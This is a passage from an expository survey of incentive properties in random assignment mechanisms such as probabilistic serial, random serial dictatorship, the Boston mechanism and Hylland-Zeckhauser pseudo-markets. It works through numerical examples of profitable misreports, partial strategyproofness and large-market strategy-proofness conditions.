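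### One lie in a growing market

Mennle and Seuken start from a market with three agents and one copy each of a, b and c. Agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. If everyone is truthful under PS, agents 2 and 3 finish b at time 1/2. Agent 2 then joins agent 1 in eating a, which runs out at time 3/4, and agent 1 eats c for the last quarter. Agent 1 therefore gets a, b and c with probabilities 3/4, 0 and 1/4.

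Now suppose agent 1 reports b, a, c. All three agents eat b, which runs out at time 1/3, and agents 1 and 2 then eat a until time 5/6. Agent 1 now gets a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/6. By lying, agent 1 loses a 1/4 chance of a and gains a 1/3 chance of b. If c is worth nothing, agent 1 is better off lying whenever b is worth more than 3/4 as much as a.

To see what happens in larger markets, let there be q copies of each object and q agents of each kind, and let one agent of the first kind tell the same lie. Truth gives this agent the same lottery as before, because the number of agents eating each object has grown in step with the number of copies. If the agent lies, 2q + 1 agents eat b, which runs out at time q/(2q + 1). By then the other q − 1 agents of the first kind have eaten q(q − 1)/(2q + 1) copies of a, which leaves q(q + 2)/(2q + 1). These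 agents, the liar and the q agents of the second kind now all eat a. There are 2q of them, so they finish it after a further (q + 2)/(2(2q + 1)). The liar's chance of a has fallen from 3/4 to

(q + 2) / (2(2q + 1)), a loss of (4q − 1) / (4(2q + 1)),

while the chance of b has risen from 0 to

q / (2q + 1), a gain of 4q / (4(2q + 1)).

If a is worth 1, b is worth v and c is worth nothing, the lie changes expected utility by

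[4qv − (4q − 1)] / [4(2q + 1)].

This is positive only if v exceeds 1 − 1/(4q). Even when v is almost 1, the gain is less than 1/(4(2q + 1)).

| Copies of each object | The lie pays if b is worth more than | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.9975 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.99975 | 0.00012 |

In a very large market, the lie amounts to swapping a 1/2 chance of a for a 1/2 chance of b, which hurts anyone who prefers a. In a finite market it also makes a run out later, by 1/(4(2q + 1)), so the liar spends that much less time on c. An agent who only slightly prefers a to b loses almost nothing from the swap and gains from the delay. That gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the general bounds behind Theorem 1.

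An agent with v = 0.9 gains from the lie when there are one or two copies of each object, and loses when there are three or more. An agent with v = 0.99 gains only with fewer than 25 copies. So with enough copies, any given agent who prefers a to b does strictly better by telling the truth than by telling this lie. But no number of copies q makes the lie unprofitable for every possible agent, because an agent with v between 1 − 1/(4q) and 1 still gains from it.

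How many agents can gain from the lie depends on how utilities are distributed. Suppose the q agents of the first kind have values of v drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected share of them who can gain is 1/(4q), which is 25% when q = 1 and 0.25% when q = 100. But the expected number who can gain is q × 1/(4q) = 1/4 at every market size.

### When truth becomes exactly optimal

The example covers one lie and one set of reports, but Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, proved a general result for PS. For fixed object types and fixed utilities of one agent, truthful reporting is a weakly dominant strategy for that agent if there are enough copies of every object type. This means that no lie does better, regardless of how many other agents there are and what they report.

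The theorem is stronger than SP-L because it rules out any gain from misreporting and holds for any list of reports. But the number of copies it requires depends on the agent's utilities.

To see why such a threshold exists, suppose we run PS twice with the same reports from everyone else, and the agent tells the truth in one run and lies in the other. Let δ be the total time during which the agent eats different objects in the two runs.

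The lie can disturb the other agents, but their reactions do not magnify the disturbance. We can measure the disturbance by adding up how much further each object has been eaten in the truthful run than in the lying run, ignoring objects where the lying run is ahead. This total rises at a rate of at most one while the lying agent eats different objects in the two runs. Another agent eats differently only if an object they want has run out in one run but not the other. They then eat that object in the run where it is left, which narrows its gap at least as fast as they can widen a gap elsewhere. The total therefore never exceeds δ.

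At any moment, the liar eats something better than a truthful agent would only if that object has run out in the truthful run but not in the lying one. Let x be the such object that ran out earliest in the truthful run. Agents ate at least q copies of x in that run in at most one unit of time, so at least q agents were eating it when it ran out. Everything those agents prefer to x has also run out in the lying run, so at least q − 1 agents other than the liar are eating x in that run. At most δ of x can remain, and they finish it within δ/(q − 1) units of time. With m object types, the liar can therefore be better off for at most mδ/(q − 1) units of time in total.

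For the rest of δ, the liar is eating something worse. Let D be the largest utility difference between any two outcomes for this agent and d the smallest. The liar gains at most D per unit of time in the good moments and loses at least d in the bad ones. Truth is then at least as good as the lie if

q ≥ 1 + m(1 + D/d).

This condition does not depend on the number of agents. For a family that values five schools at 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and no seat at 0, D/d is 5, so 31 seats at each school are enough. (The null object never runs out and does not count towards m.) If the smallest difference were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the formula would give 506 seats. These numbers are sufficient but may be much larger than necessary. Some dependence on d is unavoidable, because the lie in the example above remains beneficial until there are about 1/(4(1 − v)) copies.

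Che and Kojima apply the theorem to a whole population. If agents' utilities come from a finite list, truth is dominant for every agent beyond the largest threshold on that list. Azevedo and Budish's model of a growing market has such a list, so for agents with strict preferences, PS needs no tolerance ε once the market is large enough. If utilities can take infinitely many values, some agents may have a profitable lie however large the market is, but the share of agents for whom truth is not dominant goes to zero as the market grows.

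These results all require many copies of each object. Without them, the limits on what an agent can gain by lying are looser. *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Wang, Wei and Zhang, 2020) shows that a lie can raise an agent's utility under PS by a factor of at most 3/2 when there are as many items as agents. *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Li, Sun and Xing, 2024) gives a limit of 2 − 1/2^(n−1) for n agents and any number of items.

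### PS and RSD in the limit

Che and Kojima proved that, as the number of copies grows, PS and RSD give each agent nearly the same lottery. Because RSD is exactly strategy-proof, this also explains why lying under PS becomes unprofitable.

Their proof treats an agent's place in the random order as a time. Each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes their favourite remaining object at that time. Suppose 600 agents like a best among the remaining objects. Under PS, they together eat six copies of a between times 0.30 and 0.31. Under RSD, about six of the 600 arrive in that interval, and each takes a whole copy. Both mechanisms use up a at about the same rate, so it runs out, and the agents who wanted it turn to their next choices, at about the same time under both. An agent's chances depend only on when each object runs out, so they are nearly the same under the two mechanisms.

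The formal result holds when the object types are fixed, the number of copies of each goes to infinity, and the number of agents with each ranking, divided by the number of copies, approaches a limit. The largest difference between PS and RSD in any agent's chance of any object then goes to zero. A lie therefore cannot keep a substantial advantage under PS as the market grows, because it would then have some advantage under RSD, where lying never helps.

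This reasoning establishes only approximate truthfulness. The two lotteries can differ slightly in every finite market, and a slight difference is enough to make an agent better off lying. Che and Kojima note that their result does not imply the exact result of Kojima and Manea.

RSD's inefficiency also shrinks as the market grows, but it never reaches zero in a finite market. In the four-agent example, RSD gave each agent a 1/12 chance of getting the less preferred of objects a and b. Suppose there are instead q copies of each object and 2q agents who prefer each. PS never gives anyone the less preferred of the two.

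| Copies of a and of b | Chance of the less preferred object under RSD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Che and Kojima prove that when a market grows by exact replication, RSD is either ordinally efficient at every size or inefficient at every size. They also cite Mihai Manea's finding that, with randomly generated preferences and some further assumptions, the probability that RSD is ordinally inefficient approaches 1 as the market grows. This finding can mislead because it counts a market as inefficient however small the loss is. Testing PS only for whether any profitable lie exists can mislead in the same way. In a large market, a designer can choose RSD, which is exactly truthful but slightly inefficient, or PS, which is exactly ordinally efficient but gives a few agents a slight incentive to lie. Che and Kojima consider both mechanisms good candidates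 and see RSD's simplicity and transparency as a practical reason for its wide use.

The convergence can fail if some objects stay scarce while others multiply. In one of Che and Kojima's examples, a and b have one copy each while c and d have q. Four agents want only a or b, and under RSD each has a 1/12 chance of getting the one they like less, no matter how large q becomes. Che and Kojima consider this a minor problem because the four agents' share of the market shrinks to zero. It would matter more to a district with one very small and very popular school.

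### How different two objects must be

A threshold that depends on an agent's exact utilities is hard to turn into advice. A school district could more easily tell families that ranking schools truthfully is best if they clearly prefer each school to the next. Mennle and Seuken formalized this idea as partial strategyproofness.

Each agent's utility is scaled so that the worst object is worth zero. For a number r between 0 and 1, a mechanism is r-partially strategyproof in a given market if truth is a dominant strategy for every agent who values each object at no more than r times the next better one. The largest r for which this holds is the mechanism's degree of strategyproofness, and a degree of 1 means the mechanism is SP. PS has a degree of exactly 3/4 in a market with three agents and one copy of each of three objects. An agent in that market who values the middle object at 70% of the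 best one can do no better than report truthfully, whatever the others report.

The definition covers infinitely many utility functions, but Mennle and Seuken found an equivalent test that a computer can run. Let x_k be the agent's chance of their k-th choice when truthful, and y_k the chance when lying. The mechanism is r-partially strategyproof if, for every lie, every list of reports and every K,

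r·x_1 + r²·x_2 + … + r^K·x_K ≥ r·y_1 + r²·y_2 + … + r^K·y_K.

With r = 1, this is ordinary stochastic dominance. A smaller r puts less weight on lower choices, so a lie has to bring a larger chance of a lower choice to make up for a loss at the top. In the three-agent example, K = 2 gives

(3/4)r ≥ (1/2)r + (1/3)r²,

which holds for r up to 3/4. The same calculation with q copies gives r ≤ 1 − 1/(4q). The degree of PS in that market is therefore below 1 at every size.

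Mennle and Seuken also break strategy-proofness into three axioms. Each restricts how an agent's assignment can change when the agent swaps two neighbouring objects in their ranking, reporting b above a instead of a above b.

- Swap monotonicity: if the swap changes the agent's lottery at all, it raises their chance of b.
- Upper invariance: the swap does not change the agent's chance of any object ranked above both.
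- Lower invariance: the swap does not change the agent's chance of any object ranked below both.

A mechanism is SP exactly when it satisfies swap monotonicity, upper invariance and lower invariance. PS satisfies the first two but not the third. When agent 1 swaps a and b in the three-agent market, the chance of getting c falls from 1/4 to 1/6. With q copies, it falls by 1/(4(2q + 1)), and the agent can gain at most that much from the lie.

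A mechanism has a positive degree of strategyproofness exactly when it satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance. Under these two axioms, any lie that changes an agent's lottery lowers their chance of getting their favorite among the objects whose probabilities change. A given market has finitely many possible reports, so this loss is at least some positive amount. If the agent values every lower-ranked object at a small enough fraction of the one they are losing, their gains from lying cannot make up for the loss. But the smallest possible loss may shrink as the market grows, so the axioms alone do not show that incentives improve with size.

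With four agents and single copies of four objects, the degree of PS falls to 1/2. In one example, agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, d, while the others report b, c, d, a; c, a, b, d; and c, b, d, a. Reporting truthfully gives agent 1 a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of d, the worst object. Ranking b first gives a 1/2 chance each of a and b, and no chance of d. Agent 1 gains from this lie if b is worth more than half as much as a. The degree is also 1/2 with five agents and five objects.

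More copies of the same objects have the opposite effect. Mennle and Seuken calculated that the degree rises with the number of copies for three and four object types, and Daniel Abächerli proved in a 2017 master's thesis that it tends to 1. So for any r below 1, once there are enough copies, truth is a dominant strategy for every agent who values each object at no more than r times the next better one. The same threshold applies to all these agents, whereas Kojima and Manea's theorem gives a separate one for each utility function.

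The condition set by the degree can be stricter than a particular mechanism requires. With five agents and five objects, an exhaustive computer search found no profitable lie under PS for an agent with utilities of 7.99, 4, 2, 1 and 0, even though 4 is slightly more than half of 7.99. But no weaker condition rules out profitable lies under every mechanism with the same degree. Mennle and Seuken prove that, for any r strictly between 0 and 1 and three or more objects, if an agent's utilities fail the condition, some r-partially strategyproof mechanism gives that agent a reason to lie.

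Agents outside the protected class may gain by lying, but not by much if r is close to 1. With three objects, utilities between 0 and 1 and r = 0.99, Mennle and Seuken's proof limits the gain to about 0.06. They leave open how high r has to be in practice, and suggest using surveys or data on bidding points to learn how sharply participants in a given market distinguish between objects.

### Two mechanisms that fail in different ways

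The Boston mechanism and its adaptive variant both fail SP-L, so SP-L does not distinguish between them. The degree of strategyproofness can capture the common view that the adaptive variant is harder to game.

Consider four students and four schools with one seat each, and let a single random order break all ties. Student 1 truly ranks the schools a, c, b, d. Students 2 and 3 rank a first and b second, and student 4 ranks c first. Under the Boston mechanism, student 1 gets a with probability 1/3. Otherwise, student 1 applies to c in the second round, but c is full, and student 2 or 3 takes b. A truthful student 1 therefore ends up at d with probability 2/3. By ranking b second, student 1 would get b with probability 1/3 and d with probability only 1/3.

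That lie helps student 1 under any utilities consistent with the ranking, so no condition on how sharply students distinguish between schools can rule it out. The Boston mechanism violates swap monotonicity and has a degree of 0. Mennle and Seuken prove this for all markets with at least four students, at least four schools, and as many seats as students, provided that all schools break ties using the same order of students and every possible order has some chance of being used.

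Under the adaptive mechanism, student 1 automatically skips c and competes for b, so reporting truthfully already gives the better lottery. This mechanism satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance, and therefore has a positive degree in every market. Mennle and Seuken computed this degree with a uniform lottery and found 1/2 for three schools with 3, 6 or 9 students, and 1/3 for four schools with 4 or 8 students.

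Unlike the degree of PS, these numbers did not rise with the size of the market. A simple case shows why they can't. Suppose k schools of equal size have as many seats in total as there are students, and all the other students report the same ranking. A student who truthfully reports that ranking too has a 1/k chance at every school, but can secure a seat at the second school by ranking it first. If the best school is worth 1 to the student, the second v, and the others almost nothing, telling the truth gives an expected value of about (1 + v)/k and lying gives v. Lying is therefore better if v is more than about 1/(k − 1), which is 1/2 for three schools and 1/3 for four, regardless of the number of students.

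Unlike the original, which protects no students, the adaptive version protects those who strongly prefer one school to the next. Mennle and Seuken add that student welfare, judged by the ranks students report for the schools they get, falls as incentives improve from the Boston mechanism to the adaptive one and then to deferred acceptance.

### A rule that rewards lying in every market

Mennle and Seuken prove that a mechanism whose degree tends to 1 is both SP-L and asymptotically strategy-proof. The converse is false, and their counterexample is a rule that gives each agent a fixed object with probability (n − 1)/n and the object they ranked last with probability 1/n.

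An anonymous version is easy to construct. The mechanism draws one of the n agents at random, gives them a copy of the object they ranked last, and hands out the remaining copies to the others at random. An agent's report matters only if that agent is drawn, which happens with probability 1/n. The best report puts the agent's true favourite last. Compared with truthful reporting, this gives a 1/n chance of the favourite instead of the least favourite. Every agent who is not indifferent between the two therefore does better by misreporting, whatever their utilities and whatever the others report.

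An agent can never gain more than 1/n by lying under the last-choice rule, so the rule is SP-L. Its degree of strategyproofness is nevertheless 0 in every market. PS is also SP-L, but under PS a given agent with strict preferences has no reason to lie once the market is large enough, while under the last-choice rule the agent always does.

Under PS, an agent would not bother to lie for a one-in-a-thousand chance, because finding a profitable lie requires knowing a good deal about the other reports. This defence of the verdict fails under the last-choice rule, where agents need no such knowledge because the advice "put your favourite last" is correct for everyone. Only a dislike of lying, or confusion about the rule, would keep reports honest. If people followed the advice, a district that read the rankings at face value would conclude that its most popular schools were its least popular.

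Azevedo and Budish's strict version of SP-L does exclude the rule, because it requires truth to be strictly better than some lie in the limit. As n grows, the 1/n chance goes to zero and every report leads to the same lottery, so truth is no better than any lie.

A small change to the rule shows that strict SP-L has the same weakness. The rule again draws one agent at random and gives them the object they ranked last, but it now runs RSD for everyone else. Suppose school c has room for all the students, and a student truly ranks the schools a, c, b, d. Under RSD, this student never gets anything below c, so swapping b and d makes no difference, but if the student is drawn, the swap gives them b instead of d. The student therefore gains from lying in every finite market, whatever the others report. Yet the rule is strictly SP-L, because almost every student faces RSD, where reporting truthfully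 is clearly better than a lie such as ranking one's worst school first.

Azevedo and Budish's stronger requirement, that truth must strictly beat every lie for some distribution, would exclude this rule, but it would also exclude plain RSD, under which swapping b and d never matters. By contrast, the degree of strategyproofness is 1 for RSD and 0 for the altered rule. But it would still be 0 if the chance of being picked were one in a billion, because it depends on which agents can gain from lying, not on how much they can gain.

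## Beliefs about others' reports and known reports

SP-L limits an agent's gain from lying, averaged over the lists of reports that a distribution could produce. An agent who had seen the other reports would care only about the gain against those reports. Liu and Pycia (2012) use a condition that also covers such an agent in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*.

### Truthfulness against every list

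Liu and Pycia study mechanisms that collect strict rankings, with a fixed set of object types and a growing number of agents. A mechanism is asymptotically strategy-proof if there are tolerances ε_n, falling to zero as n grows, such that for every agent, every list of the others' reports, every lie and every k,

chance of a top-k object from the truth ≥ chance of a top-k object from the lie − ε_n.

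If utilities lie between 0 and 1, an agent then gains at most ε_n by lying. Azevedo and Budish state the condition in terms of this gain, so that it also applies to mechanisms that collect payoff types.

This condition implies SP-L, and the same n0 works for every distribution, but the converse is false. For example, the rule that runs the Boston mechanism only if nobody reports a rare type r is SP-L. But if no other student reports r, the student in the two-school market with utilities 1 and 0.8 still gains about 0.15 by lying, no matter how large the market is.

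That rule is artificial, but Azevedo and Budish find that ordinary mechanisms fail too. Of the mechanisms they classify as SP-L but not SP, only PS is asymptotically strategy-proof.

### One bid that moves the price

Azevedo and Budish explain the difference with an auction of 2n identical units, such as government bonds, to n bidders. Each bidder names a quantity and the most they will pay per unit. Every winner pays the same price per unit, which is the highest price at which bidders still want at least 2n units, or zero if there is no such price.

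Suppose all the other bidders ask for two units at $100 each. If a bidder who also values two units at $100 each bids truthfully, demand is exactly 2n, the price is $100, and the bidder makes no profit. If the same bidder asks for only one unit, demand is 2n − 1 at every positive price up to $100, so the price falls to zero and the bidder gets a unit worth $100 for free. This gain doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

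The full-support condition excludes a bidder who is certain of the other bids. Some uncertainty alone would not be enough to remove the opportunity to lower the price by asking for fewer units. If the others ask for two units at either $100 or $200, with equal probability, asking for one unit still almost always cuts the price from $100 to zero. The bidder is unsure about bids above $100, but these do not affect the price. In another of Azevedo and Budish's examples, the others ask for four units at either $100 or $25. The price is $100 or $25 depending on which bid is more common, and one bidder can change it only if the two are almost exactly balanced. Truthful bidding is therefore nearly optimal in a large market, even though the distribution has only two possible bids. Full support is stricter than necessary in some cases, but it is a simple way to ensure that the uncertainty affects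 the price.

A little uncertainty about the others' quantities makes the lie unprofitable on average. Suppose each of the others bids $100 per unit and asks for two units with probability 98%, one with probability 1% and three with probability 1%. Asking for one unit instead of two then changes the price only if equally many of the others ask for one and for three. With 100 other bidders, this happens 31% of the time. But 35% of the time the price would be zero even without the lie, so the liar gives up a free unit. The liar loses about $4 on average, and about $46 with 10,000 other bidders.

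### One report that switches the equilibrium

HZ can have the same weakness, because several sets of prices may clear the market. In one example, 400 students compete for 200 seats at school A and 100 at school B. Of these students, 199 value A at 1 and B at almost nothing, while 200 value B at 1 and A at 0.01. The last student, Carla, values B at 1 and A at 0.6. Being unassigned is worth zero, and everyone has a budget of 1.

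| Equilibrium | Price of A | Price of B | Carla's lottery | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is expensive | 1 | 2 | A for certain | 0.60 |
| A is cheap | about 0.02 | about 2 | about half A, half B | about 0.80 |

When A is expensive, the 199 students who want it buy it outright, and the 200 who want B each buy a half chance of B. Carla can afford either A for certain or a half chance of B, and she takes A. This fills every seat. When A is cheap, Carla can combine it with B and needs only a half chance of A. The other half goes to students who want B but will accept a small chance of A at such a low price.

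Suppose the mechanism always picks the equilibrium with the higher price for A, a rule that Azevedo and Budish allow. Carla can then gain by claiming that A is worth only 0.1 to her. She would no longer buy A at a price of 1, which would leave a seat empty, so only the equilibrium with the lower price remains. Her expected utility rises from 0.60 to about 0.80. The gain stays close to 0.2 if the seats and the two large groups grow in proportion, always leaving one seat at A for Carla. With this selection rule, HZ is SP-L but not asymptotically strategy-proof. Always picking the lower price would remove the gain from this particular lie.

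Carla needs very precise information to profit from lying. If fewer than 199 of the other students want A, the lie changes nothing, because A is cheap anyway. If more than 199 want it, A is expensive whatever she reports, and she can lose up to 0.1 by lying. If each of the other 399 students is equally likely to be of either kind, the chance that exactly 199 want A is only 4%. With 40,000 students, the corresponding chance is 0.4%. A student who knows only these odds loses on average by lying.

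The incentive result that He and colleagues proved for HZ applies only to what they call regular economies, where market-clearing prices are well defined. Carla's market does not approach such an economy as it grows, because her own demand becomes negligible and, in the limit, any price for A between 0.02 and 1 clears the market. The result is narrower than SP-L in this respect, but it does not need equal budgets or a bounded list of payoff types, both of which Azevedo and Budish assume for HZ.

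### When the two conditions coincide

In both examples, one report greatly changes what other agents receive. Liu and Pycia rule this out with a second condition they call regularity, which applies to mechanisms. A mechanism is regular if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that when fewer than a share δ of agents change their reports, no other agent's chance of any object changes by ε or more. RSD is regular if each object type always has copies for at least some fixed share of the agents. A few changed reports can then affect another agent only if that agent takes one of the last few copies of an object.

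For an anonymous, regular mechanism, SP-L implies asymptotic strategy-proofness. The argument uses a finite set of full-support distributions, chosen so that the shares of reports in any list are close to one of them. Given a list s, let m be the distribution close to its shares. In a large market, random draws from m almost always produce a list that, after reordering, differs from s in only a small share of reports. Anonymity makes the order irrelevant. By regularity, the agent's lottery against s is then close to the interim lottery under m, whether the agent tells the truth or lies. SP-L makes the interim gain from lying small, so the gain against s is small too. Because the set of distributions is finite, a single market size is large enough for all of them.

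The two conditions can therefore come apart only in mechanisms where a small share of agents can sharply change someone else's lottery.

Liu and Pycia use regularity to show that, in large markets, there is essentially only one good mechanism that relies on rankings. Their theorem applies to mechanisms that give each agent one object and meet four conditions:

- The mechanism is regular.
- Agents who report the same ranking get the same lottery.
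- The mechanism is asymptotically ordinally efficient, so the probability shares that agents could usefully trade, or that go to waste, shrink to zero.
- The mechanism is asymptotically strategy-proof.

In a large market, any two such mechanisms give each agent nearly the same chance of each object, whatever the reports, and the largest difference goes to zero as the market grows. Che and Kojima had proved this for PS and RSD, and the theorem extends it to every mechanism that meets its conditions.

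The proof first shows that the mechanism is nearly envy-free. Suppose agent i copies agent j's ranking. Both then get the same lottery, which regularity keeps close to the one j had before. If i gains almost nothing by copying, i can have envied j only slightly. Near envy-freeness leaves very little freedom in how an efficient mechanism can assign lotteries.

In the two-school market, where two-thirds of the students rank A first and each school has seats for one-sixth of all students, a mechanism that is exactly efficient and envy-free for all utilities must give the same chances as PS. Everyone prefers either school to no seat, so students who rank A first and students who rank B first must have the same total chance of a seat, which is 1/3. Efficiency also means that the two groups cannot both have some chance of their second choice, since they would trade. If those who rank A first had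 no chance of B, they would each get A with probability 1/3. That would take seats for 2/9 of all students, but A has seats for only 1/6. So the students who rank B first have no chance of A, and they get B with probability 1/3. The others share all of A and the rest of B, which gives each of them a 1/4 chance of A and a 1/12 chance of B.

Liu and Pycia conclude that a designer who wants a better large-market mechanism has to give up one of the assumptions. They cite Featherstone's work on the distribution of ranks as an example of the continuing search for new mechanisms. The rank-minimising mechanism produces different lotteries, but it gives up truthfulness and fails even SP-L. The theorem does not cover HZ because HZ collects utilities.

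Liu and Pycia also study mechanisms that start from an efficient deterministic procedure and assign agents to its roles uniformly at random. RSD does this with a fixed picking order. Another such mechanism gives agents random objects and then lets them trade. They prove that all regular mechanisms of this kind are asymptotically ordinally efficient. Those that are also asymptotically strategy-proof therefore lead to the same lotteries, so a city can choose between them on grounds such as simplicity or tradition.

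Liu and Pycia relax some of these assumptions. Equal treatment need only hold approximately. Regularity is unnecessary in markets where at least some fixed share of agents holds each possible ranking, however large the market grows. They describe such markets as typical, because almost all possible lists of rankings have this property when n is large. But this counts every list equally, as if all rankings were equally popular. With five schools, the property requires substantial numbers of families to hold each of the 120 possible rankings, including those that put the worst school first.

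### How rare a report can be

For some mechanisms, such as the rule with the rare type r, the market size n0 has to depend on the distribution of reports. One agent's influence on the counts of reports depends on it too. Suppose an agent in a market of size n believes that each of the others reports type r with probability 1/n. The belief has full support in every market, but the expected number of r reports stays at about one however large the market is. If the agent switches from another report to r, the total change in the probabilities of the possible counts is again twice the largest binomial probability, which here is

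2(1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

This is 0.77 for n = 10 and 0.74 for n = 100, and it approaches 2/e, or about 0.736. One agent's influence on the count of a rare report therefore need not shrink as the market grows, if the report becomes rarer at the same rate. For a type with a fixed probability, the total change goes to zero.

The rule that switches between RSD and the Boston mechanism turns this influence into a gain that persists as the market grows. Under the 1/n belief, there is about a 37% chance that nobody else reports r, in which case the Boston mechanism runs and the student with utilities 1 and 0.8 gains 0.15 by ranking B first. Otherwise RSD runs, and the same lie lowers the student's utility by 0.05. On average, the student gains about 0.02 from the lie in every large market.

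If SP-L required one n0 to work for every full-support distribution, the full-support condition would have no effect. At any market size, the interim lottery varies continuously with the distribution, so a bound on the gain from misreporting that held for all full-support distributions would also hold for those that give some reports zero probability. The bond auction would then fail the test, which would include a bidder who is certain that all the others want two units at $100.

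Even this stronger version would be weaker than asymptotic strategy-proofness. The earlier rule builds either a park or a road, whichever gets fewer votes, so a voter gains by lying only when the others split evenly. Among all i.i.d. distributions, an even split is most likely when each vote is a fair coin toss, and even then its probability goes to zero as the town grows. The same n0 therefore works for every distribution. But in a town of any size, a voter who knows that the others have split evenly can still get the outcome they want by lying.

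### What a family might know

Azevedo and Budish defend the interim test by arguing that lies like the bond bidder's "require extremely detailed information about opponent play". Carla's case supports their argument, since her lie becomes useless or harmful if she is wrong by a single student. SP-L covers families who know only roughly how popular each school is.

But families could plausibly know more than this. Suppose a district publishes the exact number of families that have submitted each report, without names, and lets one last family respond. Under an anonymous mechanism, these totals are as useful to the family as the full list, because its lottery depends only on its own report and the totals. To this family, each neighbour's report is still random, but the reports are no longer independent. If one neighbour ranked A first, the others are slightly less likely to have done so, because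 the total is fixed. No mixture of i.i.d. distributions produces this pattern, so the guarantee for uncertain beliefs does not apply.

Coordination can have a similar effect. If a parents' group agrees on how many of its members will rank each school first, a member may know that part of the total exactly. Independent reports from enough other families would still hide the effect of one lie, but a group that includes nearly everyone would leave little uncertainty about the total. A district can keep the totals secret until the deadline, but it has less control over what families tell each other.

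### Exact truthfulness in expectation

SP-L evaluates incentives on average over others' reports and allows small gains from lying. Dasgupta and Mishra (2020), in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model*, study averaging without this allowance. A mechanism is ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible for a given prior, or distribution of the others' rankings, if the expected lottery from reporting truthfully stochastically dominates the expected lottery from every lie.

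This is easy to satisfy when every ranking is equally likely and the mechanism treats all objects alike apart from how agents rank them. An agent's expected chance of an object then depends only on its place in the agent's report. Under PS with three agents and single copies of three objects, the chances are about 0.657 for the first place, 0.236 for the second and 0.106 for the third. A lie only moves these chances to different objects, so the agent does best by reporting truthfully, which gives the highest chance to their true favourite, the next highest to their second choice, and so on. Dasgupta and Mishra prove that truthful reporting is optimal under this prior for every such mechanism that satisfies elementary monotonicity, meaning that moving an object up one place never lowers the agent's chance of it or raises their chance of the object it overtakes.

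The result depends on the prior being exactly uniform. In the same three-agent market, consider an agent who ranks the objects a, b, c and thinks of reporting b, a, c. Write μ(abc) for the probability that another agent reports a, b, c, and likewise for the other rankings. Working through all the possible pairs of reports shows that the truth gives a higher expected chance of c than the lie does, by

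(1/6) · [μ(abc) + μ(bac)] · [μ(bca) − μ(acb)].

With a uniform prior, this is zero. If the ranking b, c, a becomes one percentage point more likely and the ranking a, c, b one point less likely, it is about 0.001. The agent can then slightly reduce the chance of getting their worst object by lying, which is worthwhile if a and b are almost equally good to them. If the prior shifts the other way, agents who truly rank the objects b, a, c have a reason to lie.

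Dasgupta and Mishra show that this problem is general. A mechanism is strategy-proof if it satisfies elementary monotonicity and is exactly truthful in expectation for every i.i.d. prior within some small distance of a given one. When an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in its report, exact truthfulness requires its expected chance of getting each other object to stay the same. The change in that chance is a polynomial in the probabilities of the different rankings, and if it is zero for all nearby priors, its coefficients must all be zero. So the swap leaves the chances of the other objects unchanged for every actual list of the others' reports, which together with elementary monotonicity implies strategy-proofness.

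The last step requires the mechanism to be anonymous, although Dasgupta and Mishra do not state this assumption. A mechanism that treats agents differently could make a lie profitable when agent 2 reports x and agent 3 reports y, and equally harmful when their reports are swapped. The two effects cancel out under every i.i.d. prior, yet the mechanism is not strategy-proof.

The old impossibility results therefore return if an anonymous mechanism must be exactly truthful in expectation for even a small range of priors. With at least four agents, no anonymous and ordinally efficient mechanism can meet this requirement. Averaging over others' reports admits mechanisms that are not strategy-proof, such as PS, only if the criterion also allows small gains from misreporting or the designer is confident of the exact prior.

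## One agent's incentive and the incentives of all agents together

SP-L limits how much an agent can gain by lying, but it considers each agent separately. Every agent may have a profitable lie in every finite market, as long as each gain is small. Nguyen and colleagues object that neither SP-L nor asymptotic strategy-proofness guarantees that telling the truth is exactly optimal for any positive fraction of agents. If many agents lie for small gains, the outcome may be far from the one that truthful reports would produce.

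### How much harm small gains can do

A rule that builds either a park or a road, whichever gets fewer votes, is an extreme example of the problem. In a large town where 60% of voters want the park, truthful voting leads to the road. The rule is SP-L, but each voter has a tiny incentive to lie, and if they all do, the town builds the park.

Under the last-choice rule, every agent also has a reason to lie, but the lies do little damage because the mechanism uses only one agent's report. The harm thus depends on how many agents can gain by lying and how much their reports affect everyone else.

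Under PS, both effects are small. Kojima and Manea's theorem implies that the share of agents who can gain by lying goes to zero as the number of copies of each object grows, and a few lies barely change the outcome. For example, if 1% of all students in the two-school market switch from A to B, A runs out at time 0.254 instead of 0.250.

HZ is less reassuring, because in the earlier example Carla's report alone could move the price of A from 1 to about 0.02. Liu and Pycia's regularity condition rules out such jumps. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, shows that in replicated exchange economies the effect of misreports on prices is at most inversely proportional to the number of agents if and only if demand in the original economy is strongly monotone. Roughly, this means that demand always responds to a price change by at least a proportional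 amount. Carla's market has nothing like this property, because a wide range of prices for A clears it in the limit.

### The reply from the cost of strategising

One reply comes from Azevedo and Budish's argument about what agents lose by strategising. If every agent loses at least c by working out and telling a lie, then in a large enough market truth is the better choice for all of them at once. Truth remains the better choice for these agents if a few others, who have no such loss, lie independently, as long as the distribution of reports still has full support.

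The reply requires a positive c that applies to everyone and does not shrink as the market grows. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, a c of 0.01 equals the gain from a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting the best school instead of the worst. A family that would spend several evenings on the problem for that gain has a lower c. c can also fall for many families at once. After one parent finds a profitable lie and posts it online, the others can simply copy it, and their c is then mostly their dislike of lying.

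The market must also be large relative to c, which is hard to check because the theorem's constants are unspecified. Even when the reply succeeds, it shows only that agents won't bother to lie, and they may still have something to gain by lying.

### Uniform strategyproofness

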